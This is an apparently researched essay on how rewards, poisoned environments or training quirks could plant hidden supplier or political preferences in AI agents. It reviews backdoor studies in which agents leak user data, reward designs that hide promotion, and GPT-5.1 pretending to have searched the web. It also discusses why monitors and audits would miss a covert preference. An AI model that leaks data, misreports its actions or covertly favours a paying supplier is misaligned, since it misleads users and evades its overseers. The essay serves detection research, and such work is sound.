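The attack in *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025; presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026) needed even less access. It targeted classic reinforcement learning agents that play the Atari games Pong, Boxing and Surround, not language models. A developer downloads an opponent for its agent to practise against. The opponent is built to stand still for four steps now and then, and to start losing if the learner responds with a particular sequence of moves. The game itself then rewards the learner for responding to the signal, so the attacker never has to alter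 the score.

With the signal probability set to 3%, the trained agents responded to it between 31% and 91% of the time, depending on the game, the algorithm and the type of network. The paper's headline figure of over 90% comes from the best case, a Boxing agent with a memory of earlier frames. That agent's average score dropped from about 80 to 13 when an opponent spent 30% of the game giving the signal. Liu and colleagues consider the attack hard to notice during training, but one Pong agent scored 15.3 against normal opponents, compared with 18.9 after clean training. A developer would notice this drop only by training a clean copy for comparison. The counterpart for a language model would be a simulated customer or service that becomes easier to deal with once the agent has chosen Alder.

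The experiments in *Malice in Agentland* come closer to commercial agents. The researchers planted text in a tool's output in simulated retail customer service, and in hidden parts of pages on simulated websites. The text sometimes made a stronger "teacher" agent send user data to an outside server while it recorded examples for training smaller agents. Contaminated examples made up 5% of the retail data and 2.3% of the web data. When the smaller agents later met the same text, they leaked data in 100% of retail tasks and 92% of web tasks, compared with 17% and 41% without this training. Ordinary performance also improved, with the share of retail tasks solved rising from 23% to 44%, since most of the examples were useful. The attacker needed control over a web page or a tool, but no access to the training data.

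In a separate test, the team put contaminated examples straight into the retail data and found a sharp threshold. Forty examples had no effect and 80 had almost none, but 100 examples, or 2.5% of the data, produced leaks 97% of the time. This result and the curve from PoisonBench make it doubtful that a supplier with a very small part of the training data could achieve much. Guo and colleagues' result suggests the opposite, because their 200 tasks worked about equally well in sets of different sizes. It is still unclear whether the number of tilted tasks matters more than their share of the total. This is probably the most important unknown for a supplier that sells a few hundred tasks to a developer who uses tens of thousands.

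In one variant in *Malice in Agentland* that resembles commercial steering, the planted action was to visit a website of the attacker's choice. The agent did so 69% of the time but completed only 5% of its tasks, because the detour took it away from its work. Any developer would notice such a low completion rate. An agent that chooses Alder for a job that needs a database makes no detour, so its developer wouldn't get this warning.

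Clean training afterwards may not remove what someone planted. In *Malice in Agentland*, three rounds of GRPO on 200 clean retail tasks raised the agent's success rate from 35% to 45% but left the leak rate at nearly 100%. The reward depended only on finishing the task, so it didn't discourage leaking. Imitation training on clean examples didn't help much there either. However, in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that clean imitation training considerably weakened the planted behaviour in coding agents, in one 7-billion-parameter model to a success rate of 20%. Later reinforcement learning often preserved what remained and sometimes strengthened it. An attacker who prepared the model for such cleaning in advance kept the rate at 74%, but that attacker supplied the whole model, which is much more access than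 an environment supplier has.

A supplier preference might fade more or less easily than these behaviours. They appear only with a trigger, so training on clean tasks without it gives an agent no reason to unlearn them. A preference for Alder shows up in every ordinary task that needs a database, so clean training can correct it, but only where another database does better.

### Rewarding a model for selling

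Advertising research takes the direct approach of paying a model, in reward, for promoting whoever pays. The clearest case comes from Alibaba. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Auction*, trained Qwen3-4B to write answers with advertisements worked into them. The prompt contained the user's question, 100 real advertisements and a bid for each, from 1 to 100. The reward was

sum over the ads of (bid × predicted chance of a click) − penalty for too many ads or bad formatting

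The model wrote five answers to each question and learned to prefer the highest-reward answer over clearly worse ones. A second language model simulated the users' clicks, which were used to keep the predictions up to date.

Before training, an advertiser's bid made no noticeable difference to how many clicks it got. After three rounds of training, higher bids consistently got more clicks. Simulated revenue per question rose from about 70 to 171, and the share of advertisements that users clicked rose from 44% to 76%. The number of advertisements per answer fell from 4.4 to 2.4, so an auditor who only counted brand names would have concluded that the trained model was less commercial than the original.

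The behaviour carried over to advertisements and simulated users that were not in the training set. The model had evidently learned a general rule of favouring high bidders, which it could follow because the prompt included the bids. A planted preference for Alder would require the model to remember the name without seeing a bid. The experiment therefore shows that a commercial reward changes what a model writes, but it provides little evidence about how well a model retains a preference for a particular brand.

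*AdSteer* (2026) steers a model's wording with a reward made of three terms. It gives credit for each sponsored keyword in an answer, adds credit if the steered words are ones the model might have chosen anyway, and subtracts a penalty for straying from the model's normal output. Repeating a keyword earns nothing extra. The same three terms would suit anyone who wanted a promotion to go unnoticed.

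Commercial rewards also tend to change a model's behaviour more than their designers want. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward model trained on the performance of past advertisements, which picked the better of two ads only about 57% of the time. The language model trained on it drifted towards longer texts and began to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The team had to penalise length and choose carefully among saved versions of the model.

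In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% gain in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. A supplier bonus rewards a choice rather than persuasion, so it would create less pressure to deceive. That pressure might still grow if the grader also scored the agent's explanation for picking Alder.

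### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to reward an agent for choosing one supplier in a tool-use or browsing environment and then test its choices elsewhere. The closest work is probably *ToolOrchestra* (2025), which uses GRPO to train a model to choose among tools and other models. Part of the reward depends on how well its choices match the user's preferences, including preferences for particular tools. These preferences are stated in the prompt and can change between tasks, so the agent learns to follow the user's request. The same setup could test the effect of rewarding the choice of one supplier if the preference were fixed and left out of the prompt.

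Such a test needs a run without the bonus for comparison, because ordinary training also changes which brands a model picks, by enough to be mistaken for the effect of a bonus. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, followed three open models through their stages of training and compared the brand that models tend to name first in a category with the one they tend to recommend. DPO moved the choice towards the recommended brand by 11 to 24 points. Yet when Parikh searched 260,000 of the preference pairs for requests for advice in the relevant categories, only three preferred answers and one rejected answer named the recommended brand first. In the model whose pairs were judged only by GPT-4o, the choice also moved 8 points towards the brand GPT-4o recommends (90% interval 2 to 14). That link is tentative, because Parikh had to use a newer version of GPT-4o than the one that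 judged the pairs.

A simple design could separate the effect of a planted bonus from other causes of drift. Researchers would invent several database companies, including Alder and Birch, give them equally good simulated services and list them in random order. Half of the training runs would add 0.02 to the reward for choosing Alder, and the other half would add it for choosing Birch, with everything else the same. Drift caused by the names or by ordinary training would affect both halves equally, so if Alder's share ended up at 60% in the first half and 40% in the second, the bonus would account for the gap. Telling a share of 35% from one of 30% takes roughly 1,400 independent choices in each half. Researchers would also need several separate runs in each half, because even thousands of choices by one trained model reflect the chance variation of a single run.

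An experiment could test the arithmetic by varying the size of the bonus, with and without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trains agents in five environments that would suit this test, with eight attempts per task. One is a simulated shop that scores attempts on a scale, and another is a question-answering task with search results that scores answers only as right or wrong. If the arithmetic holds, a bonus for relying on one news outlet in the question-answering task should have more effect than an equal bonus for one brand in the shop. Experiments should also vary the number of tilted tasks independently of their share of the training set, to settle whether a few hundred are enough in a large set.

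The most informative measurements would come after training. Researchers could first test the model on new tasks in the same environment, then give it the same kind of choice in a different one, such as a command line instead of a website. Finally, they could ask it in plain conversation which database it recommends. A preference that disappeared as soon as the setting changed would be of little use to Alder. If the preference persisted through all of these tests, researchers could train the model further on clean tasks from other suppliers to see whether a developer could remove it without knowing it was there.

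## Deployed models that showed preferences nobody had announced

Three cases from 2025 and 2026 give some evidence on whether a misplaced reward can change a commercial model that has gone through its developer's full training and testing. Experiments on small open models cannot settle that question. OpenAI traced one odd habit in its models to a misplaced reward and classified a second as reward hacking. In the third case, xAI's Grok 4 looked up its owner's opinions, and outsiders could not establish why. None of the three cases is known to involve an environment supplier, and nobody has shown that any of them was deliberate.

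### The goblins

Starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors, as OpenAI described in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't look especially alarming at the time.

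The habit grew again with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and OpenAI looked into where the creatures were appearing. ChatGPT users could choose a personality called "Nerdy", with a system prompt (standing instructions the developer puts before the conversation) that called for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, a rate per response about 78 times that in the rest of ChatGPT.

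The system prompt explained part of this, but not why mentions of goblins increased from one model to the next. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare attempts from reinforcement learning that contained a creature word with attempts at the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it tended to give higher scores to the attempts with "goblin" or "gremlin". Attempts with an irrelevant word would presumably score higher in about half of the datasets.

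Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as mentions of creatures rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it, from a much lower base. Attempts that mentioned creatures then went into the examples that later models learn to imitate, which OpenAI thinks made things worse. A search of GPT-5.5's examples found many goblins and gremlins, along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

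This is probably the best public evidence that a reward meant for one narrow setting can change a commercial model's behaviour elsewhere. It also suggests that the effect of a supplier's bonus could continue after its environment is gone, if attempts from that environment are reused. The experiments with triggers had given some hope that a preference for Alder would stay inside one supplier's recognisable workspace, but this evidence somewhat weakens that hope.

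OpenAI describes no comparison model trained without the reward, so its account doesn't rule out a second cause that favoured creatures everywhere, which would also make both rates rise together. OpenAI also says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1. That would fit the formula for a small bonus, which multiplies what a model already does, but it wouldn't explain where the first mentions of goblins came from.

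OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the company added an instruction for the model in Codex. The instruction, quoted by Gizmodo, was never to talk about "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. This suppresses the habit without removing it from the model. OpenAI also published a command that deletes the instruction, for users who wanted the creatures back.

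A preference for a supplier might not spread as easily as goblins did. A mention of a goblin fits into almost any answer and rarely makes it wrong, so few other rewards discourage it. Only a small share of tasks involve choosing a database, and sometimes Alder is the wrong choice and the agent loses its reward. But OpenAI's reward spread goblins without anyone intending it, and someone who wanted a preference to spread could choose training tasks for that purpose.

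OpenAI's method of finding the cause should also work for preferences for particular suppliers. A developer could group attempts at the same task by the database they used and compare the rewards. The result would be harder to interpret, because attempts using Alder might score higher simply because Alder works better, whereas mentioning a goblin doesn't improve an answer.

### Calculator hacking

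The second habit was GPT-5.1 sometimes using its browser tool as a calculator and then behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls this "calculator hacking" and treats it as a form of reward hacking. A training bug reportedly caused it by rewarding superficial use of the web tool. If a grader gives credit for opening the browser without checking what the model did there, it rewards a calculation as much as a search. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists the behaviour as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which suggests that calculating also let the model avoid citing anything.

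If that explanation is right, this is the closest known case to a bonus for Alder. Training rewarded the model for using a particular tool whether or not the task called for it, and the model kept the habit after its public release. Unlike a bonus for Alder, the bug favoured using the web tool over not using it, so no rival tool lost business. The model also misled users about what it had done, whereas an agent that chooses Alder and reports that choice doesn't mislead anyone about its actions.

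*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives the fullest measurements. The team took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed its last reply and had a newer model write that reply instead. A grading model then labelled the new replies. To check for misaligned behaviour (roughly, conduct the developer didn't intend, such as deceiving users), it also read the reasoning the newer model had written before answering. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 with a habit of calculator hacking, which it wrote about in December 2025. An automated audit of such replies, applied in hindsight, would have found the habit before release. The team knows of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT traffic from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, so the audit has only one success, on a fairly common behaviour.

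Calculator hacking was common in GPT-5.1, where it had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour that OpenAI measured in these models. Invented facts reached 322 per 100,000 responses in GPT-5.4, so calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 must have occurred in more than about one response in 310. Williams and colleagues put its rate in GPT-5.2 at 11 per 100,000. That large drop fits with OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which reports that GPT-5.2 was deceptive in 1.6% of real traffic, significantly less often than GPT-5.1.

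The habit then partly returned in GPT-5.4, at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000, three times that of GPT-5.2. This was still only about 3% of the combined total for the eight kinds of misaligned conduct that Williams and colleagues tracked. They report no specific fix, so it's unclear whether OpenAI had corrected the original reward and something else revived the behaviour, or whether the correction was incomplete.

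They had also predicted a rate of 1.7 for GPT-5.4. The real rate was about 21 times as high, making this their least accurate prediction among 20 behaviours. They mainly blame differences between the test set-up and the live product, which matter most when a reply depends on tools. A test could miss a preference for Alder in the same way if the databases in the test behaved differently from the ones agents use in deployment.

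### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Two days later the independent researcher Willison (2025), in *Grok*, described asking it whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, with a one-word answer. Grok searched the social network X for posts on the subject by Elon Musk, xAI's owner, and answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, Grok looked for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

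Users found that Grok ran similar searches for Musk's views when asked about abortion, the First Amendment and immigration, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). A question about the best type of mango did not prompt such a search. The news agency AFP saw Grok consult Musk's posts when asked whether we should colonise Mars, according to its story published by eNCA as *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*.

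The system prompt didn't appear to explain this behavior. Grok repeats its prompt on request, and neither the text Willison obtained nor the instructions for the search tool mentioned Musk. The prompt included an instruction to find sources representing all sides of controversial questions. Willison's best guess was that the model connects "Grok 4 built by xAI" with the company's owner and, when asked for its opinion, looks up the owner's. When he asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported, Grok ran several searches and wrote a long answer with a table of arguments for each side.

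xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). Asked what it thinks, the model reasons that an AI has no opinion, but it knows that xAI built it, so it searches for what xAI or Musk has said in order to align itself with the company.

This plausibly describes the model's reasoning but explains little about why training produced a model that reasons this way. Rewards could have played a part, for example if graders preferred answers that agreed with the company's positions, or if training rewarded searching for an authority whenever a question had no clear answer. The model could equally have picked up the association from text about Grok and Musk. At the time, xAI had published no system card (a developer's account of a model's training and testing), so outsiders had nothing like the training records that led OpenAI to the Nerdy reward.

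The evidence from outside is also limited. The comparison of wordings used only a few runs, and even identical wording led to different searches. xAI's explanation doesn't fit the question about Mars well, because that question didn't ask for Grok's own opinion, but someone researching Mars might well look up Musk anyway, since he runs a rocket company. A hidden instruction is unlikely but hard to rule out, because xAI had blamed an earlier incident on a line that didn't appear in its published prompts, as Willison noted that month.

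xAI's first correction was a new system prompt. By 13 July, The Decoder reports, it described deferring to its developers' public statements as not the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI and announced that a fix to the underlying model was in the works. Two days later xAI told the model to rely on independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". The promised fix to the model implies that xAI saw at least part of the cause in the training.

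No public evidence shows that anyone planted Grok's habit on purpose, so there is no basis for calling it a covert loyalty. xAI did deliberately shift Grok's politics around the same time. According to The Decoder, The New York Times found that by 11 July xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the newspaper's test questions, though not on social topics such as abortion. Some of this shift came from instructions in the system prompt, which take effect at once and need no training. A political tilt in a chatbot's answers is therefore weak evidence that its training rewarded that tilt, unless the tilt also appears when the model runs without its usual prompt.

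### How soon anyone would notice a preference for a supplier

The three habits differed greatly in how easily users could see them and how long they lasted.

| Habit | What users could see | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Goblins | Odd words in ordinary answers | November 2025 to at least late April 2026 |
| Calculator hacking | An answer that seemed to follow a web search | November 2025 to at least late March 2026 |
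| Grok 4 and Musk | A log of searches containing Musk's name | About six days, if the new prompt worked |

People discovered Grok's habit fastest because the log showed the principal's name next to a question where it didn't belong. The mentions of goblins were just as visible, but OpenAI took about four months to connect them to the Nerdy personality, even though it had full access to its training records and the word was easy to count.

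A preference for Alder would probably last longer than any of these preferences because it would be harder to notice. The user of the restaurant-booking application sees a working program and a reasonable choice of database. The agent's log shows it reading Alder's documentation and installing Alder, just as it would if it had weighed the options fairly. If Alder came up 175% more often after a new release, that could mean Alder was growing. Coding agents already differ in which suppliers they pick, so a change between two versions would hardly stand out.

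The monitoring that caught calculator hacking would not help much in finding a model that favours a company. None of the 20 behaviours that Williams and colleagues list is of this kind. They also look for new kinds of misalignment, and they designed the GPT-5.4 audit, with about 700,000 conversations, to find even rare behaviours, down to one in 35,000 responses. But the sample left out traffic from Codex and from other companies' software, where agents probably choose most databases. The audit also regenerated only the last reply in each conversation, so if an earlier model had already installed Birch, the new reply would not show what the new model would have chosen.

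Above all, the graders judge one reply at a time. A single reply that picks Alder is defensible, and the bias shows up only across many replies. With calculator hacking, by contrast, one reply was enough to show that the model had pretended to search.

OpenAI monitors the coding agents its own staff use. A monitoring model rates the severity of the agents' conduct from 0 to 4, and people mainly read the cases rated 3 or 4. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test of how the monitor handles misconduct that its instructions don't mention. The company removed one category at a time from the instructions and had the monitor rate known cases again. Of the cases previously rated 3, about 95% still got at least a 2, but fewer than half got a 3. OpenAI is building further review stages to bring up unusual cases rated 1 or 2. Those stages might catch a new kind of sabotage, but an agent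 that installs a good database would presumably get a 0.

Outsiders have less data. Williams and colleagues repeated their method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and most of the estimated rates were within about a factor of three of the real ones. Anyone could run those conversations through several developers' models and count the products they recommend. But the collection consists of chats from 2023 and 2024, so it would show which database a model recommends when a user asks, but very little about which one an agent installs on its own.

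## Benchmarks that compare models from different developers

Outsiders can learn more about what agents install by giving models from several developers the same job and comparing the services they choose. Researchers have done this mainly for cloud computing, where a few large companies sell nearly equivalent products and some also make language models. Other researchers have asked models from different countries the same political questions. Both kinds of comparison show clear differences between developers, but the causes are much harder to determine.

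### Models with favourite suppliers

The first large study began when one of its researchers asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to fix a bug in a speech-recognition program built on Dragonfly, an open-source framework. Gemini rewrote the program to use Google Speech Recognition, a paid service that the prompt hadn't mentioned. GPT-3.5 Turbo, given the same prompt, fixed the bug and kept Dragonfly.

To find out how common this was, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, collected 30 kinds of task that need an outside service, such as sending email or processing payments, and generated 17,014 prompts for seven models. Some prompts asked for new code. The others supplied code that already used a particular service and asked the model to debug it, translate it into Java, extend it, test it or tidy it up.

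For new code, the team used the Gini index to measure how unevenly each model spread its choices among suppliers. The index is 0 if every supplier gets an equal share and approaches 1 if one supplier gets everything. The median was 0.80. DeepSeek V2.5 had the highest average, and in speech recognition 98.6% of its answers used Google's services. Google doesn't own DeepSeek, so a lopsided choice doesn't show that a model's developer is affiliated with the supplier. The index measures concentration but does not measure who benefits from it.

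Popularity doesn't fully explain the models' preferences. In the market report that Zhang and colleagues used, Amazon had 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft had 23%, but the models used Amazon in more than 30% of their code for cloud hosting and Microsoft in only 2%. Market share is only a rough measure of what models read in training, since a company can spend heavily on Microsoft's cloud without publishing any code. The prompts also asked for "open-source services", which may have put some suppliers at a disadvantage. Across 15 kinds of work for which Google, Amazon and Microsoft all sell something, most models leaned towards Amazon, while Gemini preferred Google in 8. This isn't clear evidence of self-preference, because Meta's Llama 3.1 also preferred Google to Amazon.

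When the prompt included code, the models replaced the service it used with another company's in 11,582 cases, about 2% of answers. The rate ranged from 1.4% for DeepSeek and Llama to 3.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most replacements occurred during translation and debugging, because these tasks often lead a model to restructure the whole program. The models most often switched to Google's services and away from Microsoft's. In a small user study, 87% of participants didn't notice the replacement and accepted the code.

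Telling the model to keep the named service cut the average replacement rate from about 30% to 10% on a smaller set of prompts, which deliberately included many known to trigger replacements. Asking it to be fair and objective didn't help, and the rate with that instruction was about 44%.

### VIBench and the comparison with unaffiliated models

To detect self-preference, a benchmark has to show that a model picks its owner's services more often than other models do. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026), from the universities of Zurich and Mannheim, introduces VIBench for this purpose. The benchmark has 20 Python programming scenarios, including file storage, translation and login systems, and in each, several cloud companies offer a suitable service. Ten of the 13 models tested are affiliated with one of five "ecosystems" (a company's whole range of services):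 Google, Amazon, IBM, Alibaba, and Microsoft together with OpenAI. The other three, DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.1 Fast, have no known tie to any of the five and serve as controls.

Each scenario has four small tasks. The researchers put each task in three ways (a plain description, a program with gaps to fill, and a description with a list of suitable services) and collected five answers to each version, for 60 answers per model and scenario and 15,600 in all. A program then searched the code for signs of each ecosystem, such as the names of imported software packages. An answer that used two ecosystems counted as half for each. After the researchers corrected the program against 400 hand-labelled samples, it agreed with the human labels on 397 of them.

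For each scenario, the score of an affiliated model is

difference = model's rate of choosing its own ecosystem − controls' rate of choosing that ecosystem

and the final figure is the average over the 20 scenarios, weighted by the number of answers. One scenario concerns messaging services, which pass messages between programs. In the example that Catal and colleagues show from it, every model used Google Cloud Pub/Sub, except Amazon's models, which used Amazon's service. Suppose all the answers in the scenario followed this pattern. Gemini would choose Google 100% of the time, but so would the controls, and its difference would be zero. Amazon's Nova Pro would choose Amazon 100% of the time against 0% for the controls, a difference of +100 percentage points (pp). If Nova Pro behaved just like the controls in the other 19 scenarios, its final score would be +5 pp.

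The example also shows why the subtraction is useful. The prompt calls the task "Pub/Sub Messaging", which is a general technical term but also the name of Google's product, so the wording may push every model towards Google. The subtraction removes any such effect because the controls get the same prompt.

The table gives the rates over all scenarios. The controls' rates are averages of the three models' published figures, so a few differences are 0.1 off from what subtracting the rates would give.

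| Model and ecosystem | Own ecosystem, single answers | Controls | Difference (pp) | Difference in agent runs (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google | 47.0% | 28.2% | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google | 23.8% | 28.2% | −4.5 | +16.3 |
| Nova Pro, Amazon | 37.9% | 25.7% | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| Nova-2 Lite, Amazon | 11.8% | 25.7% | −13.8 | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, Microsoft/OpenAI | 35.1% | 27.2% | +7.9 | +18.2 |
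| GPT-5.4, Microsoft/OpenAI | 27.7% | 27.2% | +0.5 | +6.9 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash, Alibaba | 3.3% | 0.3% | +3.1 | not tested |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus, Alibaba | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.0 | +3.3 |
| Granite 4.0 H Small, IBM | 3.2% | 0.2% | +2.9 | +2.4 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny, IBM | 2.8% | 0.2% | +2.6 | not tested |

In single answers, six of the ten affiliated models had a statistically significant positive difference, and two had a significant negative one. GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus did not differ significantly from the controls. Results differed sharply between models from the same company. A deliberate policy of self-promotion at Google or Amazon would presumably have shown up in both of that company's models, though the negative results don't rule out a policy that worked on only one.

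Effects for small suppliers look minor when measured in percentage points. IBM's models chose IBM only about 3% of the time, but that is more than ten times the controls' rate. A change of that size could matter a great deal to a small database company like Alder.

### Agent runs

In the agent version, a model had to write ten Python files in one session. Four matched the single-answer tasks, two held shared helper code, and four did unrelated jobs that also needed an outside service. Ten models, seven of them affiliated, could do this, and they completed 2,000 runs. All seven affiliated models had a significant positive difference, and for six of them it was significantly larger than in single answers.

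Not all of these increases mean that a model favoured its owner more. GPT-5.4 chose Microsoft and OpenAI services slightly less often in agent runs (26.8%) than in single answers (27.7%). The gap between GPT-5.4 and the controls grew because the controls' rate dropped from 27.2% to 19.9%, mostly because of Mistral's model. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a clearer case, since its own rate of choosing Google rose from 47.0% to 71.4%.

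Catal and colleagues repeated the runs with different agent software. Gemini 2.5 Flash (+37.2 pp) and Nova Pro (+22.9 pp) still strongly favored their owners' services, but the small effects for Qwen 3.6 Plus and IBM's Granite disappeared. The two large effects are therefore probably real, but whether they hold for newer models is unknown. Google has since moved on to Gemini 4.

Models often chose the same company in the unrelated files as in the first. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in the first file, as it did in 75.6% of runs, Google services accounted for 90.3% of its choices in the four unrelated ones. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the corresponding figures were 40.9% and 79.3%. The researchers describe this as a possible path to lock-in, where leaving a supplier becomes expensive. But a model that favors Google would often choose it in later files whatever it had used in the first, so the 90.3%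 doesn't by itself show that the first choice influenced the rest. Using one company for everything can also be good engineering, because it means one account and one bill. Qwen 3.6 Plus rarely started with Alibaba, but when it did, Alibaba accounted for 77.8% of its later choices, which hints that the first choice does matter. That figure is based on nine runs, and its 95% interval is 44% to 100%.

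### Why listing the alternatives did not reliably help

In single answers, the difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from +30.9 pp with a plain description to −3.5 pp with a list of alternatives, which should weaken a habit. But with the list, the difference rose from +4.9 to +16.8 pp for Nova Pro and from zero to +9.2 pp for Qwen3 Coder Flash.

This is probably because a list mentions the owner's service as well as its rivals. Mentioning Google makes little difference to Gemini, since most models often choose Google anyway. Models hardly ever bring up Alibaba's and IBM's services unprompted, so for those companies' models the list mainly adds an option. This matches the formula for a small bonus, under which a preference has little effect on an option that almost never comes up. In a further test that supports this explanation, four affiliated models chose their owner's service in 0.7% of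 answers when it was left off the list, compared with 26.3% when it was listed, even though the prompt allowed unlisted services.

The list had different effects again in agent runs. It barely changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference (+39.3 pp without it, +39.1 with it) but reduced Nova Pro's from +51.0 to +10.6. Agents chose their owner's ecosystem 67.3% of the time when it came first in the options and 30.2% when it came last, a gap nearly as large as the biggest effect in the benchmark. The main runs used a random order, so position didn't favour any ecosystem, but a user who pastes in an alphabetical list of suppliers may influence the agent more than its owner does.

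Catal and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence of intent or of what causes the preference. VIBench evaluates only finished code. Google's engineers may have trained Gemini on many good in-house examples, or on environments that happened to run on Google's cloud, and either would lead to the same code as rewarding the model for choosing Google.

### Political questions put to models from several countries

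When researchers compare Chinese models with others on political questions, they know who the principal would be and roughly which answers it would prefer, because the Chinese government has published its requirements. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and many services must pass a security assessment before release. Because the rules are public, following them isn't a covert loyalty in the sense used here, although users of a product built on a Chinese model may not know where the model came from.

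The best-known tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It asked 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

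NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025, gives actual rates, not just a ratio, for a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English. CAISI had expanded its set of questions since September, so these scores can't be compared with the ones from that month. The published findings of NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, cover only capability and cost, so there is no later figure to show a trend.

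CAISI is not a neutral party, because President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* describes a government memo about similar testing by the State and Commerce Departments. Commercial rivals also run such tests. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that the German developer Aleph Alpha tested Chinese models on 967 sensitive topics and judged only 17–41% of their answers balanced. Chinese evaluators have the opposite interest. China Media Project's *How AI Is Tested for Loyalty* (2025) describes Chinese benchmarks with questions on the Party's political theory, which can reward answers that U.S. government tests would penalize.

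Academic work without these interests mostly supports CAISI's basic finding. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, each in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused 10% to 60% of the time, and the other five at most 2.8%. To check whether Chinese models are just more cautious or less capable, Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 questions on less sensitive topics and found a much smaller gap. A version of ChatGLM released before the 2023 rules had the lowest refusal rate among the Chinese models. This is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but ChatGLM also has academic origins, and Pan and Xu say their study doesn't establish a cause.

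Refusals are becoming a poorer measure of pro-China bias. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, tested 25 recent models for the company Vals AI and found that most of the newer Chinese ones rarely refuse and often endorse official positions instead. Some also criticise the Chinese government freely, and some non-Chinese models occasionally repeat its narratives. Most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in simplified Chinese than in English, though the difference was much larger for Chinese models. Chinese models generally showed less bias when told that a company in the United States was using them. An American company that tests only in English could therefore miss much of the bias.

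Ozerov also ran the Chinese models inside coding-agent software, where their pro-China lean typically decreased. In VIBench, the preference for an owner's services was larger in agent runs. Both results may hold, since answering a political question inside a coding tool is a very different task from choosing a database for a program. A preference measured in chat therefore doesn't show whether that preference will grow or shrink when the same model works as an agent.

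In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues compared ten models and found that the overall gap in political refusals between Chinese and other models depended on which models they included. A comparison within each model was more informative. They changed only whether a request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place, and the Chinese models refused substantially more often when it concerned China. These models also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the purpose was a peaceful rally supporting the government. General caution doesn't easily explain that pattern, which resembles what earlier research found about censorship on Chinese social media.

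*InfoOps Bench* (2026) similarly distinguishes caution from censorship by comparing how often models comply with requests involving 50 factual claims critical of China and a set of harmless claims. Ten of the 19 models treated the two sets about equally, with compliance less than 10 percentage points lower for the critical claims. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with requests involving the critical claims (83%) than the harmless ones (70%), so its refusals seem to come from a general wariness of politics.

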